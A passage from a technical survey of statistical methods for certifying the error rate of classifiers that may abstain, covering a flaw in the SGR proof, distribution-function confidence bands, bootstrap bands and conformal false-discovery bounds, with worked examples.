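| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

The published bounds are too low for δ = 0.001. In the first row, the search took 13 steps and kept 3,911 of 5,000 images, with 31 errors. The paper's equation gives a bound of 1.5% at level 0.001/13, and 1.3% even at the undivided level of 0.001. If the true risk were 0.99%, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time. The test results suggest that the true risks were close to or below the targets, but the reported counts do not support 99.9% confidence in the published bounds.

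SGR also has a lower limit on the risk it can certify. A reviewer of Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper calculated that with δ = 0.001 and 500 calibration cases, the algorithm could not certify a risk below 1.8%, whatever the data.

### The gap in the SGR proof

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof applies the union bound to the ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps of the search, as if the threshold tested at each step did not depend on the labels. Every threshold after the first does depend on them, because the search moves up or down according to how many errors it found. The tenth step could test any of up to 512 thresholds. A union bound over every threshold the search might test would need a level of about δ/n, or 0.0001 in the running example. At that level every bound in the ten-row table is above 6%, so the user could certify none of the rows.

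The proof can be repaired if the candidate thresholds are fixed before calibration and selective risk is monotone, meaning that lowering the threshold never reduces it. A threshold is safe if its true risk is at or below the target, and unsafe otherwise. By monotonicity, every threshold above a safe one is also safe.

1. Imagine an ideal search in which every safe threshold passes and every unsafe one fails. Its path depends only on the true risks, so the calibration labels cannot change it. It contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ thresholds.
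2. The real search follows this path until a test gives the wrong result.
3. If that wrong result is a safe threshold failing, the search moves up and stays above that threshold. Everything it tests from then on is safe, so it can no longer pass an unsafe threshold.
4. The first unsafe threshold to pass must therefore lie on the ideal path. Each unsafe threshold on that path passes with probability at most δ/⌈log₂ n⌉, so the union bound limits the total to δ.

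This proves that SGR certifies an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv make a stronger claim in their theorem, that the numerical bounds computed at all steps hold simultaneously. If the target is 5% and SGR reports a bound of 4.6%, the argument above supports only the 5% bound.

Step 3 fails without monotonicity. In the population with three score groups, selective risk is 3.2% at 50% coverage, 4.4% at 25% and 6.8% at 12.5%. With a 5% target, the ideal search passes the threshold at 50% and moves to higher coverage. But with 1,000 calibration cases and level 0.01, the threshold at 50% passes only if it has 13 errors or fewer, and the expected number is 16. In roughly seven calibration sets out of ten, the real search fails at both 50% and 25%, then tests the unsafe threshold at 12.5%. A false pass there is very unlikely, since it would require no errors in about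 125 kept cases, but the union bound does not include this threshold because it is not on the ideal path.

A second difficulty is that SGR takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration scores, so even the ideal search path changes from sample to sample. Leaving out the boundary case does not solve this, because Balaji's argument applies only to ranks chosen in advance, and SGR chooses its ranks during the search.

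These gaps do not show that SGR fails with probability above δ. Balaji simulated a different procedure, whose starting point depends on the labels and which also lacks a proof. The risk at its chosen threshold exceeded the target in at most 7.9% of draws, within the allowed 10%.

The gap seems to have attracted little attention. One of the three published reviews describes the correction as Bonferroni's, and none addresses whether the search path depends on the labels. Geifman's later slides, *Uncertainty Estimation and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, repeat the union bound over iterations. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses SGR to decide which molecular identifications from mass spectra to accept, and restates its guarantee unchanged. Someone who needs a complete proof can use a fixed list of thresholds or ranks instead.

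### Including the choice of score in the list

The list can contain choices besides thresholds. A hospital that wants to compare several confidence scores and keep the best can list every combination of score and threshold, then divide δ by the number of combinations.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati divides δ = 0.05 equally among 315 rules, so each gets about 0.00016. There is one rule for each combination of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration budgets (250, 500 and 1,000 images). The thresholds are quantiles of the scores on a separate set of images, so there is no boundary case to leave out. The same 315 bounds apply to both target risks, 5% and 10%, so δ does not have to be divided further.

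For a 5% target, the certification floor is 171 cases. It would have been 118 if Gogulapati had examined only one score at one budget, with 21 thresholds. Making the list fifteen times as long therefore raises the floor by 45%, which matters most at the smallest budget.

The best single score was entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. At the 5% target, the thresholds certified with entropy kept 70.8% of test images with 250 calibration images, 80.6% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. In the 250-image case, the kept calibration images must have included no errors, since a single error would have raised the number of kept images required to about 220. A score based on distances between the network's internal features ranked errors less well and yielded no certified threshold at this target with 250 or 500 images.

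With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy threshold kept 846, of which 15 were errors. The corrected bound was 4.03%, and the error rate on the kept test images was 2.05%. Gogulapati attributes the gap between observed risk and target to the correction for 315 rules, but the spacing of the thresholds also contributes. The thresholds are about five percentage points of coverage apart, so the user must stop at the last one that passes, even if a slightly lower threshold would also have met the target. At the 10% target, entropy's certified coverage was 94.0% with both 500 and 1,000 images, because the extra labels were not enough to certify the next threshold on the list.

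## Bands over every threshold from distribution-function inequalities

Bounds over a finite list of thresholds don't cover the values between them, and each threshold the user adds leaves less of δ for the others. Inequalities for distribution functions avoid both problems because they hold at every threshold simultaneously.

The distribution function of a random number X is F(x) = P(X ≤ x). Its empirical version, F̂(x), is the share of n independent draws that are at most x. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1956 that the largest gap between the two is small with high probability, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. With that constant, the DKW inequality is

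P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for some x) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For gaps in one direction only, the right-hand side is exp(−2nε²), provided that value is at most 1/2. The inequality holds for every distribution, including those that produce ties.

The one-directional bound is identical to Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a single x fixed in advance, so covering every x requires no larger margin than Hoeffding's inequality gives for one. This is possible because Hoeffding's inequality is loose at any single point. In a large sample with F(x) = 1/2, a gap whose probability it bounds at 5% occurs only about 0.7% of the time.

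### A band from two distribution functions

Coverage φ(θ) is the probability that a score is at least θ, which is one minus a distribution function. The joint error rate J(θ) has the same form if we replace the score of every correct case with −∞ and keep the scores of the errors. J(θ) is then exactly the probability that the modified score is at least θ, so the DKW inequality applies to the modified score's distribution, with all n calibration cases as draws.

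Write φ̂ and Ĵ for the calibration estimates, and let ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), so that exp(−2nε²) = δ/2.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, J(θ) ≤ Ĵ(θ) + ε at every θ.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, φ(θ) ≥ φ̂(θ) − ε at every θ.
3. By the union bound, both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, wherever φ̂(θ) > ε,

R(θ) ≤ (Ĵ(θ) + ε) / (φ̂(θ) − ε).

In the running example, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.10, so ε ≈ 0.039. With 600 cases kept and 21 errors among them, the bound is (0.021 + 0.039)/(0.600 − 0.039), or 10.6%. The lowest bound in the ten rows is 10.5%, at 70% coverage. At 10% coverage the bound is 65%.

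The user cannot certify any threshold at 5% risk. Rearranging the band shows that this target requires φ̂ ≥ 20Ĵ + 21ε, so even with no errors among the cases it kept, the system would have to keep at least 81% of all cases. Certifying the 60% point at this target would take about 20,400 labels if the proportions there stayed the same.

Two small changes tighten the band at no cost. The second step can bound the share of cases that the system keeps and gets right, C(θ), instead of coverage. Since R = J/(J + C), the two margins cancel in the denominator, and the band becomes

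R(θ) ≤ (Ĵ(θ) + ε) / φ̂(θ),

wherever the estimate of C is at least ε. This lowers the bound at 60% coverage from 10.6% to 9.95%. Alternatively, a user with a very large set of unlabelled cases can measure coverage almost exactly, because coverage does not depend on the labels. All of δ can then go to the joint error rate, which brings the bound down to about 9.2%.

### Where the width comes from

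The original band adds a margin of ε(1 + R̂)/(φ̂ − ε) to the empirical risk R̂. Because ε is the same at every threshold, this margin grows quickly as the coverage φ̂ falls.

The constant ε is also much too large for rare events. At the 60% point, the standard error of the estimated joint error rate is about 0.0045, so ε is more than eight standard errors. Where the true joint error rate is below 0.039, the upper bound Ĵ + ε cannot fail, because Ĵ is never negative. If the true curve resembles the estimated one, this holds up to about 70% coverage, which is most of the range that interests the user.

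*Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) applies the ratio construction to regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. A prediction counts as an error if it misses by more than a tolerance the user chooses. The method estimates an upper limit on the size of the miss for each case and accepts the case if this limit is low enough. To choose the cutoff with a guarantee, it computes a ratio of the form above on a separate validation set and takes the most permissive cutoff that passes.

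Barreto and colleagues apply the DKW inequality to coverage, but for the joint error rate they use a more general bound, whose margin is

2√(ln(2(n+1))/n) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.10, this margin is 0.217 instead of 0.039. On the running example, their certificate would give 43% at 60% coverage and at best 34% across the ten rows. They remark that more refined techniques would give a DKW-type bound up to a constant factor, but the modified score gives such a bound directly, with Massart's constant.

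Their experiments use 13 data sets and test other rules for choosing the cutoff, not this certificate. The largest validation set had about 5,400 cases. Even if the model had accepted all of them and made no large errors, the certificate at δ = 0.10 would have been 10.3%.

### A version for one fixed target

A user who has fixed α can avoid the ratio. Selective risk is at most α exactly when

G(θ) = E[(error − α) · 1(kept)] = J(θ) − αφ(θ) ≤ 0,

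where "error" is 1 for a wrong case and 0 for a correct one, and 1(kept) is 1 if the score is at least θ and 0 otherwise. Since φ = J + C, this is the same as G = (1 − α)J − αC. Suppose that, at every threshold, J exceeds its estimate by at most ε₁ and C falls short of its estimate by at most ε₂. Then

G(θ) ≤ Ĝ(θ) + (1 − α)ε₁ + αε₂.

At α = 5%, a gap in C matters only one nineteenth as much as an equal gap in J, so C needs only a small share of δ. Allocating 0.096 of δ to J and 0.004 to C gives a margin of 0.035. At 50% coverage, the most favourable point in the table, Ĝ is 0.012 − 0.025 = −0.013, so the user still cannot certify anything. The 60% point would now require about 15,200 labels.

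This form shows only whether the risk is at most α, not how large the risk is. The two inequalities behind it do not involve α, so a user could still switch to a 3% target later, although the division of δ would no longer be optimal.

A sharper method would bound the largest value of G − Ĝ directly, without dividing δ. At the 60% point, (error − α) · 1(kept) has a variance of about 0.02, far below the worst case of 0.25 that DKW allows for, so the margin could be much smaller. But this margin would be valid for only one α, and computing it usually requires simulation.

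### Bands whose width follows the variance

The standard deviation of F̂(x) is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), which is largest where F = 1/2 and shrinks toward both ends. Several bands use this fact. Each is based on a statistic that measures the largest discrepancy between F̂ and F, and contains every F for which the statistic is at most the value it exceeds with probability δ.

Anderson and Darling's statistic divides each gap by its standard deviation:

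max over x of √n |F̂(x) − F(x)| / √(F(x)(1 − F(x))).

If c is the critical value, the band at x consists of all b with √n |F̂(x) − b| ≤ c√(b(1 − b)). This inequality is quadratic in b, so the band's limits have a closed form. The band is weak at the ends of the distribution, where, as Sarkar and Kuchibhotla explain, counts of a few cases follow a Poisson distribution instead of a normal one. A single draw unusually close to either end can make the whole statistic large. The lowest draw alone pushes it above c with probability about 1/c², and so does the highest. A two-sided 99% band therefore needs c to be about 14 or more, compared with 2.6 at a single point, and this large c widens the band everywhere.

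Berk and Jones replaced the standardised gap with a measure suited to small counts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins:

K(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

K(a, b) measures how poorly a coin with heads probability b explains an observed share a of heads, and it is zero when a = b. The Berk–Jones statistic is n times the largest value of K(F̂(x), F(x)) over all x. Owen turned it into a confidence band in 1995. With critical value κ, the band at x contains every b with nK(F̂(x), b) ≤ κ, and a computer can find its two limits by bisection.

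The width of this band is roughly 2√(2γF(1 − F)) + 2γ, where γ is of order (ln ln n)/n. Near the ends, where F or 1 − F is about 1/n, the second term dominates and the width shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. In the middle, the width shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), slightly more slowly than the DKW band. The iterated logarithm appears here, as it does for the running average of errors, because the statistic gives every scale equal weight and a larger sample contains more scales.

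Dümbgen and Wellner removed this disadvantage in *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014), which appeared in its journal version in 2023. They subtract an allowance from nK that is larger near the ends. For a value t of the distribution function, the allowance is C(t) + νD(t), where

C(t) = ln ln(e/(4t(1 − t))) and D(t) = ln(1 + C(t)²),

and ν is a constant above 3/4. (This C is unrelated to the share of correct kept cases.) At each x they use the smallest allowance for any t between F̂(x) and F(x). With ν = 3/2, it is zero at t = 1/2 and about 2.7 at t = 0.02. The ends can then fluctuate more without raising the critical value for the middle. The resulting band is about as accurate as Owen's in the tails, and its width shrinks like 1/√n or faster everywhere.

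### Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's simultaneous guarantee

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use these bands for prediction sets, where "coverage" means the probability that a set contains the true answer. Each candidate answer has a score that measures how badly it fits the case, and the prediction set contains all answers with scores up to a cutoff t. Its coverage is therefore F(t), the distribution function of the true answer's score. Given any lower band ℓ(t) for F, the analyst chooses a cutoff with ℓ(t) ≥ 1 − α for each desired level 1 − α, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the resulting sets reach their levels simultaneously.

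Their theorem also limits how far the sets' probability of containing the true answer can exceed 1 − α. The excess is at most the amount by which ℓ exceeds 1 − α at the chosen cutoff, plus the full width of the band there. For the DKW band and scores without ties, this sum is at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 1/n, or about 2.5 percentage points for 10,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.10.

They also calculate how cautious the DKW band is at a single level that the analyst had fixed beforehand. For α ≤ 1/2, it fails there with probability at most

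(δ/2)^(1/(4α(1−α))).

This is 5% at α = 1/2 and δ = 0.10, but about one in seven million at α = 5%. An analyst who wants 95% prediction sets therefore gets far more protection than they asked for, and larger sets as a result.

In a simulation with 10,000 calibration cases, repeated 100 times, the sets from both the DKW and the Dümbgen–Wellner bands reached all their levels together in roughly the share of runs that the theory guarantees. Ordinary conformal sets fluctuated above and below their levels. The Dümbgen–Wellner band gave narrower sets at the extreme levels. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, again with 10,000 calibration cases, it gave smaller sets than DKW, and they met their levels more closely.

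With only 300 calibration cases from a data set of aircraft wing noise measurements, the Dümbgen–Wellner band was better for α up to 0.25 and DKW was better above that. Narrowing a band at one point usually widens it at another, so neither band is best everywhere. For selective risk, the band's width at the ends matters most, because a useful system has a small joint error rate at every threshold.

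Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, also compared DKW with Berk–Jones. They calibrated a cutoff on an automatic toxicity score to keep the average toxicity of a language model's worst responses below a target. They used 10,000 prompts, 60% of them for calibration, and a second toxicity model in place of human raters. Both bands met the targets, and Berk–Jones was less conservative.

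A third method, which Chen and colleagues designed for this one risk measure, was less conservative than either band. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas the bands' guarantees hold at any sample size. The bands also cover every weighted average of the loss quantiles at once, which does not help a user who needs only one.

Chen and colleagues use a form of the Berk–Jones band that bounds the distribution function F separately at each of the n ordered observations. For continuous data, F at the i-th smallest observation follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, which gives an exact bound for each rank. All n bounds have the same failure probability, chosen so that the probability that any of them fails is δ. Because bounds at neighbouring ranks tend to fail together, this common failure probability is higher than the δ/n that the Bonferroni correction would give.

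### From prediction sets to selective risk

A guarantee for prediction sets needs a band for one distribution function. Selective risk needs two, for the joint error rate J and the share of correct kept cases C. The user computes an upper band J⁺ for J and a lower band C⁻ for C, each with failure probability δ/2. Because J/(J + C) rises with J and falls with C, with probability at least 1 − δ

R(θ) ≤ J⁺(θ) / (J⁺(θ) + C⁻(θ)) for every θ.

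When the user bounds J, every correct case has a modified score of −∞, so many scores are tied. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla prove that ties are harmless for the Dümbgen–Wellner statistic because they can only make it smaller. They construct a continuous distribution that agrees with the tied one at all its jumps, so the statistic for the tied distribution is a maximum over fewer points. The same argument works for the Berk–Jones statistic.

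For n = 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.05 on each side, the one-sided Berk–Jones critical value κ is about 5.2 by a normal approximation. At 60% coverage, the upper bound on the joint error rate is then 3.9%, compared with 6.0% under DKW. The share of all cases that are kept and correct is estimated at 57.9%, with a lower bound of 52.8%. The upper bound on selective risk is therefore 3.9/(3.9 + 52.8), or 6.9%.

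The table compares four bands on the running example, all with δ = 0.10. The last column gives exact binomial bounds at level δ/n = 0.0001, which hold at all n ranks by the union bound. That column omits the small correction for the case on the boundary.

| Cases kept | Empirical risk | DKW ratio | DKW with correct cases | Berk–Jones (approx.) | Exact bound at every rank |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
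| 100 | 1.0% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| 300 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 600 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 700 | 4.4% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| 800 | 5.8% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| 900 | 7.8% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.6% |
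| 1,000 | 11.0% | 15.5% | 14.9% | 14.5% | 15.1% |

Berk–Jones nearly halves the lowest bound, from 10.5% to 5.7%. It still certifies none of these rows at 5%, whereas the list of ten thresholds certified four. If the proportions stayed the same, certifying the 60% point would take roughly 4,000 labels instead of 20,400.

The four bands almost agree near full coverage, because errors are no longer very rare and adapting their width to the variance helps little. At 10% coverage, the Berk–Jones bound is less than a sixth of the DKW ratio.

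The Berk–Jones band is narrower than the DKW band at the ends but wider in the middle, and here the extra width affects only the share of correct kept cases. Using DKW for that share and Berk–Jones for the joint error rate would lower the bound at 50% coverage from 5.7% to 5.6%. Dümbgen and Wellner's correction would also help this user little, because it improves the same part of the calculation and most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 errors.

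Every band must have some width, even where the system has made no errors. With κ = 5.2, the upper bound on the joint error rate is still about 0.5% at a threshold that accepts no calibration errors. At 5% coverage, this alone would allow a selective risk of around 10% or more.

### Bounds that scale with the number of cases kept

The ratio construction estimates two shares of the whole population and then divides them. A user can instead bound the error rate among the kept cases directly, with a margin that depends on the number of kept cases.

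Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, needed such a bound for a classifier that decides how much evidence to use while looking at the data. To label a new point as +1 or −1, their classifier examines the k closest training points, starting with k = 1. It increases k until the average label differs clearly from zero, and answers "don't know" if that never happens. The margin for an average over k points is

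c₁√((ln n + ln(1/δ))/k),

where c₁ is a fixed constant. The growing neighbourhoods of a single point are nested, just like the sets of most confident cases. Without a margin that holds for every k, the classifier could stop at an average that looks clear only by chance, just as someone searching a risk-coverage curve can settle on a lucky threshold.

For thresholds on one score, the constant is easy to find. By Balaji's argument, the cases above a given rank behave like independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality at level δ/n for each rank, together with the union bound, gives

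R ≤ R̂ + √((ln n + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

at every rank, where m is the number of cases above it. With labels of +1 and −1, whose average moves twice as much as an error rate, this amounts to c₁ = √2 for a one-sided bound.

On the running example, the formula gives 16% with 200 cases kept, better than the 25% from the DKW ratio. With 600 cases kept, it gives 12.3%, worse than the ratio's 10.6%. The direct bound avoids dividing by coverage, but Hoeffding's inequality still does not use the fact that errors are rare. Exact binomial bounds at the same level do, and they produce the much lower figures in the table's last column. These figures require no simulation or approximation and are never more than 0.7 percentage points above Berk–Jones.

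Balsubramani and colleagues make their guarantee hold for every new point at once by multiplying ln n by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the neighbourhoods, which measures how many different subsets of the data the neighbourhoods can pick out. Choosing among many scores would require a similar increase.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, uses the same type of margin for a different purpose. In Wang's setting, an analyst discards suspicious calibration cases before constructing prediction sets, and uses the same data to choose the cutoff for discarding from K candidates. The margin is √(ln(2K/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of remaining cases and β is the failure probability. It comes from applying the DKW inequality to the remaining cases for each candidate and dividing β by K. The bound accounts for the choice of cutoff, but it gives a numerical guarantee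 only if the analyst has separate information about how far discarding has distorted the data.

Relative-deviation bounds apply the same idea to the joint error rate. They limit the gap between a probability and its estimate in proportion to the square root of the probability, so that rare events get a narrow margin. In the standard form, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with probability at least 1 − δ′

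J(θ) ≤ Ĵ(θ) + 2√(Ĵ(θ)L/n) + 4L/n for every θ, where L = ln(2n + 1) + ln(4/δ′).

The inequality has an attractive form but large constants. With n = 1,000 and δ′ = 0.05, L is about 12, and the last term alone is 0.048, more than the whole DKW margin. At the 60% point, the bound on the joint error rate is 10.1%, compared with 6.0% from DKW and 3.9% from Berk–Jones. With a million labels and the same error rates, the bound would still be slightly wider than DKW at that point. The constants are large because the inequality applies to far more general families of sets than thresholds on one score.

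*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) is most useful for showing how the difficulty of the problem changes with coverage. It studies an auditor who wants to refute a vendor's claim that some acceptance rule on a fixed menu keeps, say, at least 90% of cases with an error rate of at most 10%. The paper writes the joint error rate as the overall error rate minus the fraction of all cases that are both deferred and wrong. Only that fraction changes from rule to rule, and when a rule defers no more than about a tenth of cases, its estimate fluctuates much less than that of a rate spread over the whole population. Relative-deviation bounds then show that the auditor needs fewer labels at high coverage, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

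For the audit itself, Cieślak and Czyżewski use exact binomial bounds, which adapt to small proportions without tuning. They compared these bounds with a DKW certificate on stored outputs of image and multimodal classifiers, with a coverage floor of 90%. The DKW certificate was too wide to refute anything, and a Bonferroni correction needed several times as many labels as their exact test. Their menus can also include rules that accept several separate ranges of scores, and the DKW margin for such a rule grows with the number of ranges.

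## Bands calibrated by resampling and simulation

The union bound does not account for the tendency of bounds at neighbouring thresholds to fail together. The user can estimate how often this happens by resampling or simulating the whole curve many times, and then widen the band only as far as necessary.

Suppose the band adds q standard errors to the empirical risk, with the same q at every threshold. With δ = 0.10 and a normal approximation, a single threshold fixed in advance needs q = 1.28. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 2.33 for ten thresholds and 3.29 for 200. In the running example, allowing for correlation between the estimates lowers these two values to about 2.1 and 2.4, if both sets of thresholds run from 10% to 100% coverage. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) uses such bands for regression estimates at many thresholds.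 It cites a 2019 result by Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller that the simulated q is the smallest valid one for bands of this form. The advantage over Bonferroni is greatest when neighbouring estimates are highly correlated.

### The Gaussian multiplier bootstrap

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato developed this method for the largest of many correlated sums, in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012). Sesia and Svetnik use it to build their uniform band for selective risk. It starts from the influence term of each calibration case i at each threshold θ, which measures how much that case moves the estimated risk:

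hᵢ(θ) = 1(case i is kept) × (errorᵢ − R̂(θ)) / φ̂(θ).

A deferred case has an influence of zero. At 60% coverage in the running example, each of the 21 kept errors has an influence of 1.61 and each of the 579 correct kept cases has an influence of −0.058, so the influences sum to zero. In a large sample, the estimation error R̂(θ) − R(θ) behaves like an average of n such influences.

1. Compute σ̂(θ), the standard deviation of the influence terms, at every threshold on the list.
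2. Draw one random weight ξᵢ for each case from the standard normal distribution, and use the same weights at all thresholds.
3. At each threshold, compute the standardised deviation Z(θ) = Σ ξᵢhᵢ(θ) / (√n σ̂(θ)).
4. Record the largest Z(θ) over all thresholds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and let q be the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded maxima.
6. The band is U(θ) = R̂(θ) + q σ̂(θ)/√n.

The shared weights reproduce the correlation. If an error that the system keeps at both 50% and 60% coverage receives a large weight, the simulated deviation rises at both thresholds, as it would if the calibration set contained more such errors. The user does not need a lower bound, so the maximum is one-sided and all of δ goes to the upper bound.

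The simulation also accounts for variation in the error rate, which the overlap alone does not capture. The sets at 50% and 60% coverage share five sixths of their cases, which would give a correlation of 0.91 if the error rate were constant. The correlation of their influence terms is only 0.76, because nine of the 21 errors in the larger set are among the hundred cases that the smaller set excludes.

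### Why the band is only approximate

The multiplier bootstrap replaces a ratio with a linear approximation, treats error counts as normal, and estimates their correlations from the same data. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the error of their approximation often shrinks as a power of the sample size. This result justifies the method for large samples but does not guarantee that the failure probability is at most δ with 1,000 cases.

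The table compares the band for ten thresholds, using q = 2.1, with exact binomial bounds.

| Cases kept | Errors | Exact pointwise bound | Exact bound at level 0.01 | Multiplier band (approx.) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 2 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 9 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 500 | 12 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 600 | 21 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| 800 | 46 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
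| 1,000 | 110 | 12.4% | 13.5% | 13.1% |

In the first two rows, the simultaneous band is lower than the exact bound for a single threshold, so it is too low. With only one or two errors, the distribution of the error count is far from normal, and the estimated standard error is unreliable. At 600 cases the band looks reasonable, but most of its advantage comes from the normal approximation. A Bonferroni band that used the same approximation would give 5.25%, so allowing for correlation lowers the band by only about 0.2 percentage points.

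If the system has made no errors on the cases it kept, all the influence terms are zero and the band has no width, just as the usual interval of two standard errors would have none. At low coverage, Sesia and Svetnik replace σ̂ with a 95% upper confidence bound on the standard deviation, to guard against an estimate that is too small by chance. They also compute the band only at thresholds that select at least 15 patients. At the other thresholds they set the bound to 1, because a finite-sample bound corrected for the whole list would be too wide to be useful.

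The 15-case rule is a rule of thumb, and the number of errors matters more than the number of cases. A system with a true risk of 10%, the target in Sesia and Svetnik's study, makes no errors on 15 kept cases about 21% of the time, and a system with a true risk of 5% makes none about 46% of the time. An ordinary error-rate study should therefore also require a minimum number of errors, or use exact bounds where errors are few. Sesia and Svetnik's data are less likely to produce a band of exactly zero width, because some patients leave follow-up early and the method therefore uses estimated outcomes that are not all 0 or 1. In their simulations on oncology data, the band kept the failure rate within the allowed 10%.

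### Exact simulation from ranks

The multiplier bootstrap has to estimate how the curve varies, because that variation depends on the unknown error rates. The ranks of exchangeable cases need no such estimate, because their distribution is known. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, as with independent draws from one population. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses the known distribution of ranks to bound the share of errors among the cases selected from a new batch of m unlabelled cases.

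Their method gives each new case a conformal p-value, which compares its score with those of the calibration cases. For a system that keeps or defers cases, the most efficient version of their construction becomes

pⱼ = (number of calibration errors with a higher score than case j + Uⱼ) / (n + 1),

where Uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the running example, a new case that falls between the 21st and 22nd calibration errors has a p-value of about 2.1%. The p-value is thus close to the estimated joint error rate at that case's score, and keeping every case with pⱼ ≤ t is almost the same as setting a score threshold.

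If the labels of the new cases were known, all n + m cases could be ranked together, with the errors first, in order of score, followed by the correct cases. By exchangeability, the new cases are equally likely to occupy any m of the n + m positions. The p-values computed from this ranking, which Song and colleagues call oracle p-values, therefore have a joint distribution that depends only on n and m. The oracle p-values cannot be observed, but their joint distribution can be simulated by drawing n + m uniform random numbers and ranking the last m against the first n.

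When the system gets a new case wrong, the oracle p-value equals the ordinary one. When the system gets it right, the oracle p-value is larger than the share of errors in the calibration set, which is about 11% in the running example. So for any t below 11%, the number of oracle p-values at or below t equals the number of kept errors in the batch.

Write F(t) for the share of the m oracle p-values that are at most t. The algorithm finds an envelope G that lies on or above F everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ:

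1. Simulate B independent copies of F.
2. For each copy, compute T, the largest value of (F(t) − t)/σ(t), where σ is a function chosen in advance.
3. Add an extra value of infinity to the B results, and let T̂ be the 1 − δ quantile of these B + 1 values.
4. Set G(t) = t + T̂σ(t), or 1 if that is smaller.

The real F is one more draw from the distribution that produced the copies, so its T is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The probability that the real T exceeds the 1 − δ quantile of these values is at most δ, and replacing the real T with infinity can only raise that quantile. The envelope therefore holds with probability between 1 − δ and 1 − δ + 1/(B + 1).

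This is true for any number of simulations, but with too few the envelope is useless. At δ = 0.10, eight simulations always give T̂ = ∞, while nine give the largest of the nine values. With more simulations, the height of the envelope varies less between runs. A user who reran the simulations with different random seeds and kept the lowest envelope would lose the guarantee.

### How the statistic shapes the envelope

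The simulation calibrates any statistic correctly, so the user can choose σ to make the envelope narrow where it matters, provided they choose it before seeing the new batch's p-values. Song and colleagues compare four statistics with n = m = 100.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses a constant σ. Its envelope is a straight line parallel to the diagonal and, like the DKW band, is too wide at small t. It is still lower than the analytic line that Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain derived in 2024 from a DKW-type inequality for the same p-values.

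Higher criticism uses σ(t) = √(t(1 − t)), which is almost exactly proportional to the standard deviation of F(t). The envelope narrows towards t = 0, but extreme values near the ends widen it in the middle, as with Anderson and Darling's statistic.

Truncated higher criticism computes the maximum only between t = 0.01 and t = 0.99. The envelope is constant below t = 0.01, at its value there, and equals 1 above t = 0.99. In the comparison, this envelope stayed close to the simulated curves over most of the range, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov was slightly better only near t = 0.5. Song and colleagues also vary the exponent of t(1 − t). A smaller exponent makes the envelope flatter, and a larger one makes it narrower at small t and wider in the middle. They find 0.5 a reasonable compromise.

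Their Berk–Jones envelope was too conservative over most of the range of t, and only sometimes competitive for t below 0.1. Selective classification usually needs only these small values, because t is close to the joint error rate, so the envelope's poor performance at larger t matters less.

In the running example, with a new batch of 1,000 cases and t = 2.1%, a normal approximation gives an envelope of about 69 errors with Kolmogorov–Smirnov but about 40 with truncated higher criticism. If the system keeps 600 of the new cases, the bounds on the error share among those 600 are 11.5% and 6.7%, respectively.

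### From the envelope to the error share

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of selected cases that are errors, or zero if nothing is selected. If the system keeps N(t) of the new cases at level t, then with probability at least 1 − δ

FDP(t) ≤ m G(t) / N(t) for every t at which N(t) is at least 1.

Unlike in the bands for selective risk, the denominator needs no confidence bound, because the user can count how many cases the system keeps.

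Song and colleagues then improve the bound with a refinement from Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2019). Suppose the bound allows at most 20 errors among 500 kept cases and at most 34 among 510. Even if all ten additional cases were wrong, there could be only 30 errors among the 510, so the user can replace 34 with 30. In general, if B(s) bounds the number of errors at level s, the refined bound is

B*(t) = the smallest value of B(s) + N(t) − N(s) over all s ≤ t.

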